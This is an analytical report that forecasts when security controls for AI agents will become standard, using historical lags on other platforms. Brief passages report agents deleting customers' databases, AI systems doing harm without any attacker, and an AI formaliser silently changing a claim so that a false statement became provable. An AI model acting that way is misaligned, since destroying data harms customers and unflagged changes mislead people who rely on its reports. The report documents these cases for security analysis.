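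The incident rate for agents is unknown as well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 344 verified cases that affected companies between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, an AI system did the harm without any attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, but only 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Neither source gives the number of agents in use, so the rate that the model needs can't be calculated from these counts.

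An average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses affect companies. A large company might hardly notice a $200,000 incident every year, but a single one might put a small company out of business.

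## What delay does the lag model predict for AI agents?

On older platforms, the median lag after mainstream adoption was 8 years to a secure default and 8 or 9 years to majority coverage. If agents became mainstream in 2026, the same lags would put both milestones in about 2034. But an equally reasonable version of the lag model gives 2029, and another gives no date until something forces a change.

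### The four platforms side by side

The table gives lags in years from mainstream adoption. Adding the figure in the second column gives the lag from launch. "Over" means the control still hadn't arrived by 2026. The last column leaves out problems with no coverage data.

| Platform | Launch to mainstream adoption | First dedicated control | Published baseline | Secure default | Majority coverage |
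|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 9 | −5 to −1 | 0 to 3 | 8 to 26 | 16 to over 26 |
| Cloud | 9 | −4 to 4 | 1 | 7 to over 11 | About 8 to 10 |
| Smartphones | 5 to 6 | −5 to 2 | 0 | −5 to over 13 | −4 to 5 |
| Containers | 4 to 5 | −3 to −2 | −3 to −2 | −2 to over 8 | Unknown |

Between them, the platforms had 11 dated security problems, two on the web and three on each of the others. Sorting the lags for all 11 gives the shortest, middle and longest:

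| Control milestone | From launch | From mainstream adoption |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated control | 1, 4, 13 | −5, −2, 4 |
| Published baseline | 2, 6, 12 | −3, 0, 3 |
| Secure default | 1, 17, 35 | −5, 8, 26 |
| Majority coverage (six problems) | 2, 17.5, 25 | −4, 8.5, 16 |

Partial defaults count as defaults here. Three problems still have none, and the middle figure of 17 assumes they will take longer than that.

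The first controls and baselines usually arrived before or around the same time as mainstream adoption. Most of the delay came afterwards, while people waited for protections to be on by default or took time to turn them on.

### Why 11 lags are weaker evidence than they look

The cases aren't independent. The cloud, smartphones and containers all launched between 2006 and 2013, and some of the same organizations were involved in several cases. Google makes Chrome and Android and started Kubernetes, Palo Alto Networks bought both cloud and container security firms, and the Center for Internet Security wrote the baselines for both cloud and containers. A change of priorities at Google could have changed several lags at once. The three cloud problems also share a launch date, an estimated adoption date and a checklist.

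Hindsight also shaped the choice of milestones. A block on public storage buckets became a milestone because buckets leaked and the block worked, but nobody could have picked it in 2006. The control that matters most for agents in 2035 may not exist yet, or may be one that few people now take seriously.

The lag model's biggest weakness is probably missing data, because five of the 11 problems have no date for majority coverage. If all five take longer than the six with dates, the median lag rises from 17.5 to 25 years when measured from launch, and from 8.5 to 16 years when measured from mainstream adoption.

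### If the lag is a fixed number of years

The simplest version assumes that security takes a set time however fast the platform spreads. That would make sense if the delay came mainly from processes with their own pace, such as writing standards or replacing old systems. Agents launched in 2023 and became mainstream in about 2026, which gives these middle dates, with the shortest and longest lags in brackets:

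| Milestone | Counting from launch | Counting from mainstream adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure default | 2040 (2024–2058) | 2034 (2021–2052) |
| Majority coverage | 2040–2041 (2025–2048) | 2034–2035 (2022–2042) |

The predicted ranges are too wide to plan around. The early end of the range for secure defaults has already passed, and none of the three main problems with agents has a secure default.

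### If the lag shrinks with adoption time

A second version assumes that everything speeds up together, so a platform that spreads three times as fast also gets its controls three times as fast:

predicted date = launch + *r* × (mainstream adoption − launch)

The ratio *r* is the time from an older platform's launch to the adoption of a security measure, divided by the time that platform took to become mainstream. The cloud took 9 years to become mainstream, and half of Amazon's servers enforced the hardened metadata service 19 years after launch, so *r* is 19 / 9, or about 2.1. Agents took about 3 years to become mainstream, so the model predicts a lag of 2.1 × 3, or about 6 years, from 2023 to 2029.

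The lag model predicts that AI agents will reach both secure defaults and majority coverage in about 2029, based on the middle ratios of 1.9 and 2.0 respectively. The largest known ratios give 2035 for secure defaults and 2031 for majority coverage. These dates are the same whether the count starts from launch or from mainstream adoption.

Four of the six ratios for majority coverage lie between 1.9 and 2.1, but this is weak evidence for a general rule that coverage takes twice as long as adoption. Three of those four come from the cloud, and two of them use the latest possible date.

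Containers fit the rule poorly. They became mainstream in about five years, so a ratio of 1.9 predicts a secure default for container images in 2022 or 2023, but none had appeared by 2026.

The result is also sensitive to when ordinary companies reach mainstream use of agents, which is the least certain date in the calculation. If they only get there in 2028, the predicted date for majority coverage moves from 2029 to 2033, because each year of delay in adoption adds two years to the prediction.

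### If something has to force the change

In the third version, time alone raises coverage very little. Coverage stays low until a default, a mandate or a costly breach takes the decision away from individual owners, as often happened on older platforms. The prediction is then the date of that trigger plus the time a control takes to spread.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest possible such triggers for agents. Official MCP development kits could warn users whose agent connects to an unverified server, and large companies or government agencies could refuse to use critical servers without verification. Neither can work until the protocol defines the relevant security feature, and it hasn't yet defined many of them.

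The trigger dates in this table are guesses. The spreading times come from the older platforms.

| Trigger | Assumed date | Time to majority coverage in the past | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest agent makers turn on a strict default | 2027 | 1 year (phone sandbox) to 3 years (metadata service) | 2028–2030 |
| A binding rule | 2027 | 1.5 to 2 years to the deadline (federal HTTPS order, payment card clause) | 2028–2029, for those it binds |
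| A costly breach or a scare | 2028 | 3 years (Android updates after Stagefright) to 6 years (metadata service after Capital One) | 2031–2034 |

The lag model can't make a prediction without a trigger, and moving the trigger by a year moves the prediction by a year. Even a breach may not be enough to make a protection standard. User namespaces are still off by default in Kubernetes, seven years after the runC flaw let attackers escape from containers.

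On the other hand, very few people need to agree before MCP gets a stricter default, because its governance rules give two lead maintainers "ultimate authority" over the protocol's direction. Bucknall and colleagues worry about the legitimacy of that arrangement, but it could make change much faster than on the web, where browser makers and millions of site owners all had to act. Replit and Railway have already made this kind of change on a small scale, tightening their systems after agents deleted customers' databases.

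### Checking the versions against what has already happened

The middle predictions for majority coverage run from 2028 to 2041. Agents have already passed two earlier milestones, so we can also check what each version of the model would have predicted for those, except the forced-change version, which doesn't cover them.

| Milestone | Fixed, from launch | Fixed, from mainstream adoption | Proportional | What happened |
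|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated control | 2027 | 2024 | 2024–2025 | 2024 to 2026, depending on the problem |
| Published baseline | 2029 | 2026 | 2026 | 2025 to 2026 |

A fixed lag from launch predicts a date that is too late every time. The other two versions do well, but the test can't show which is better because they differ by less than the uncertainty in the dates. Both of these versions also depend on dating mainstream adoption to 2026, which is uncertain. The test is also generous, since agents still have no baseline by the stricter standard used for the cloud.

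### AI makes some defences much cheaper to build

All these lags date from a time when people wrote nearly all security software by hand. That has changed most in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has some property for every possible input. A small, trusted program then checks the proof.

The usual benchmark for formal verification effort is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

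The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can try only some inputs, whereas Claude had to prove that the compiled program would finish normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude patched the bugs it found.

The gap between 20 person-years and a few weeks overstates the gain, because Claude proved a much weaker property. Its proofs show that the programs don't crash, which is valuable, but seL4's proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says.

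The proofs cover 239 entry points and do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the whole run of one x86 program on Linux. Leip believed it was the first such proof to be published.

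A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system made *x* a whole number without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Anthropic's project reduced this danger by working on the compiled programs and taking the properties to be proved from existing tests. Even so, seL4's developers warn that users may expect a verified system to have properties that nobody has proved.

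Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this has now happened. The evidence is a boom in start-ups and in interest from leading developers. Nobody has measured what share of software is formally verified, so the forecast is still open if "mainstream" means adoption by half of a named population.

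Proofs could strengthen the software around an agent's model, such as a sandbox or a program that checks permissions. They can't determine which sentences in an email the agent should obey, because nobody can state that as a precise property, and prompt injection still has no complete fix. A crash-proof library also doesn't help if the owner gives the agent access to everything.

Faster engineering shortens only part of a lag. Amazon took seven years to harden its metadata service, and customers took six more to enforce the new version on half of their servers. If AI had cut the engineering to a few months, the total would have fallen from 13 years to between six and seven. The delay for user namespaces in containers would have shrunk more, because most of its ten years went to waiting for changes to Linux and Kubernetes.

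Fixing flaws has a similar bottleneck. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to collect 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). Outside firms had checked 1,900 and confirmed 91% of them, but the projects had received only 1,596 reports and completed 97 fixes. The model was finding flaws far faster than people could deal with them, though Anthropic had announced the programme less than two months earlier and many more fixes may have followed.

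### Attackers now need days

Attackers usually exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure, if they exploit it at all. In data from the security company Rapid7, 71% of exploitation began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found that 63% of 332 flaws were attacked within a week, and 36% within a day. Attackers are quicker when working attack code is public. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that they attacked 91% of such flaws within 48 hours.

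*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a much slower figure. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The median is raised by old flaws that attackers began exploiting long after publication.

All these figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Garrity counted 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number published had grown by 45% in six months. So attackers have become faster but are not yet exploiting many more new flaws.

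AI can't explain most of the drop in the time between a fix and the first attack. Google and its security firm Mandiant estimate that this time fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI was much use to attackers (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*). Their estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning the typical exploited flaw was attacked a week before a fix existed. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), though attackers' use of AI often leaves no trace.

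Defenders haven't kept up. Moody's found that companies take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026). Verizon's median patching time grew by 11 days in a year (Tenable, 2026). The chief executive of HackerOne, which sells help with finding and fixing flaws, said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that defenders are months, and sometimes years, behind.

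Rules are tightening in response. A US government directive now calls for patches within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and starting in 2028 it will shorten that period to 30 days (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*).

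Attackers already target AI products. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in Garrity's count, 28 were in products such as agents, AI gateways and tools for building models. Attackers broke into Langflow, which people use to build AI workflows, then stole credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Intruders did much the same in Tesla's Kubernetes cluster in 2018.

Faster attacks raise the number of incidents per system each year without lengthening the lag, so the same lag does more damage. They could even shorten it if a serious breach comes sooner and forces a change. Anthropic expects powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, but says attackers could gain the advantage first if developers release the models carelessly. In that case, the lag would do the most damage in its early years, when the fewest agents have controls.

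### What forecasters expect

The research firm Gartner has published a series of dated forecasts about the security of AI. None of these has come due:

- **2027:** Gartner (2025) expects agents to halve the time it takes to exploit exposed accounts. Gartner (2025) expects more than 40% of AI-related data breaches to come from improper use of generative AI across borders. DBTA's *Predicts 2026* lists a Gartner forecast that, through 2027, abuse of agents built for particular tasks will cost four times as much as abuse of systems with several agents.
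- **2028:** Gartner (2026) expects 25% of breaches to come through agents. Gartner (2026) expects half of all work on responding to incidents to involve custom-built AI applications. More than half of large companies will have adopted dedicated AI security platforms, according to a Gartner forecast in Security Point Break's *AI Apps Will Consume 50% More Incident Response Time by 2028* (2026).
- **2029:** Gartner (2026) expects 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year, up from 3% in 2025.
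- **2030:** Gartner (2025) expects "guardian agents", which monitor other agents, to make up 10–15% of the market for agents.

The forecast for security platforms best fits the proportional version of the lag model, which predicts majority coverage in 2029. But a company can buy a platform and leave half its agents outside it, so adoption could come years before coverage.

The forecast for major incidents is gloomier, with a fivefold increase by 2029. The rate is per application, so growth in the number of applications can't explain the increase. Such a rise would be surprising if controls were about to cover most agents, unless attacks grow even faster or the controls don't prevent much. Aaron Lord, the Gartner analyst quoted with the forecast, blames MCP's design, which put ease of use ahead of security.

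Gartner's best-known number deserves some suspicion, partly because Gartner sells advice to the companies it is warning. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reported an earlier version, in which the 25% would come from abuse of agents by outsiders and malicious insiders. Eighteen months later, Gartner kept the percentage and the year but changed the cause to weak machine identities and missing controls. Agents are spreading so quickly that an unchanged figure looks more like a round guess than a calculation. The forecast may also be impossible to check in 2028, because Verizon's main categories don't include agents.

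### What to watch for by the end of 2027

Repeating the 2026 scan of live MCP servers, which found OAuth on 30% of them, would provide the most useful evidence. If the share rises in a straight line from mid-2026, the versions imply quite different figures 18 months later:

| Version | Share reaches half in | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from mainstream adoption | 2034–2035 | About 33% |
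| Proportional | 2029 | About 40% |
| Forced change | Depends on the trigger | About 30%, or a sudden jump |

The straight line is a simplification, since adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. Many open servers are only demonstrations, so researchers would also need to compare the same kinds of server in both years. Otherwise, a change in the mix of servers could hide a difference of seven points.

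If protection jumps, comparing newly installed agents with older ones should help explain why. Datadog made the same comparison for cloud servers. Much better protection on new agents would suggest that a default had changed. If old and new agents improved together, owners would probably be making the change themselves, which better fits a gradual version of the lag model.

If the MCP specification makes authorisation compulsory for remote servers by the end of 2027, that default will have arrived years earlier than both gradual versions of the lag model predict. This would be evidence for forced change, and the evidence would be stronger if the decision came within months of a serious breach. If the maintainers instead respond to a breach with another optional setting, as Amazon first did with its storage buckets, the fixed lag becomes more believable.

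The prediction also depends on the assumption that AI agents reach mainstream adoption in 2026. If a broad survey at the end of 2027 finds that fewer than half of ordinary companies use agents, that date was too early. If mainstream adoption comes in 2028 instead, the middle date for a secure default moves to 2036 under the fixed lag and to 2032 or 2033 under the proportional lag.
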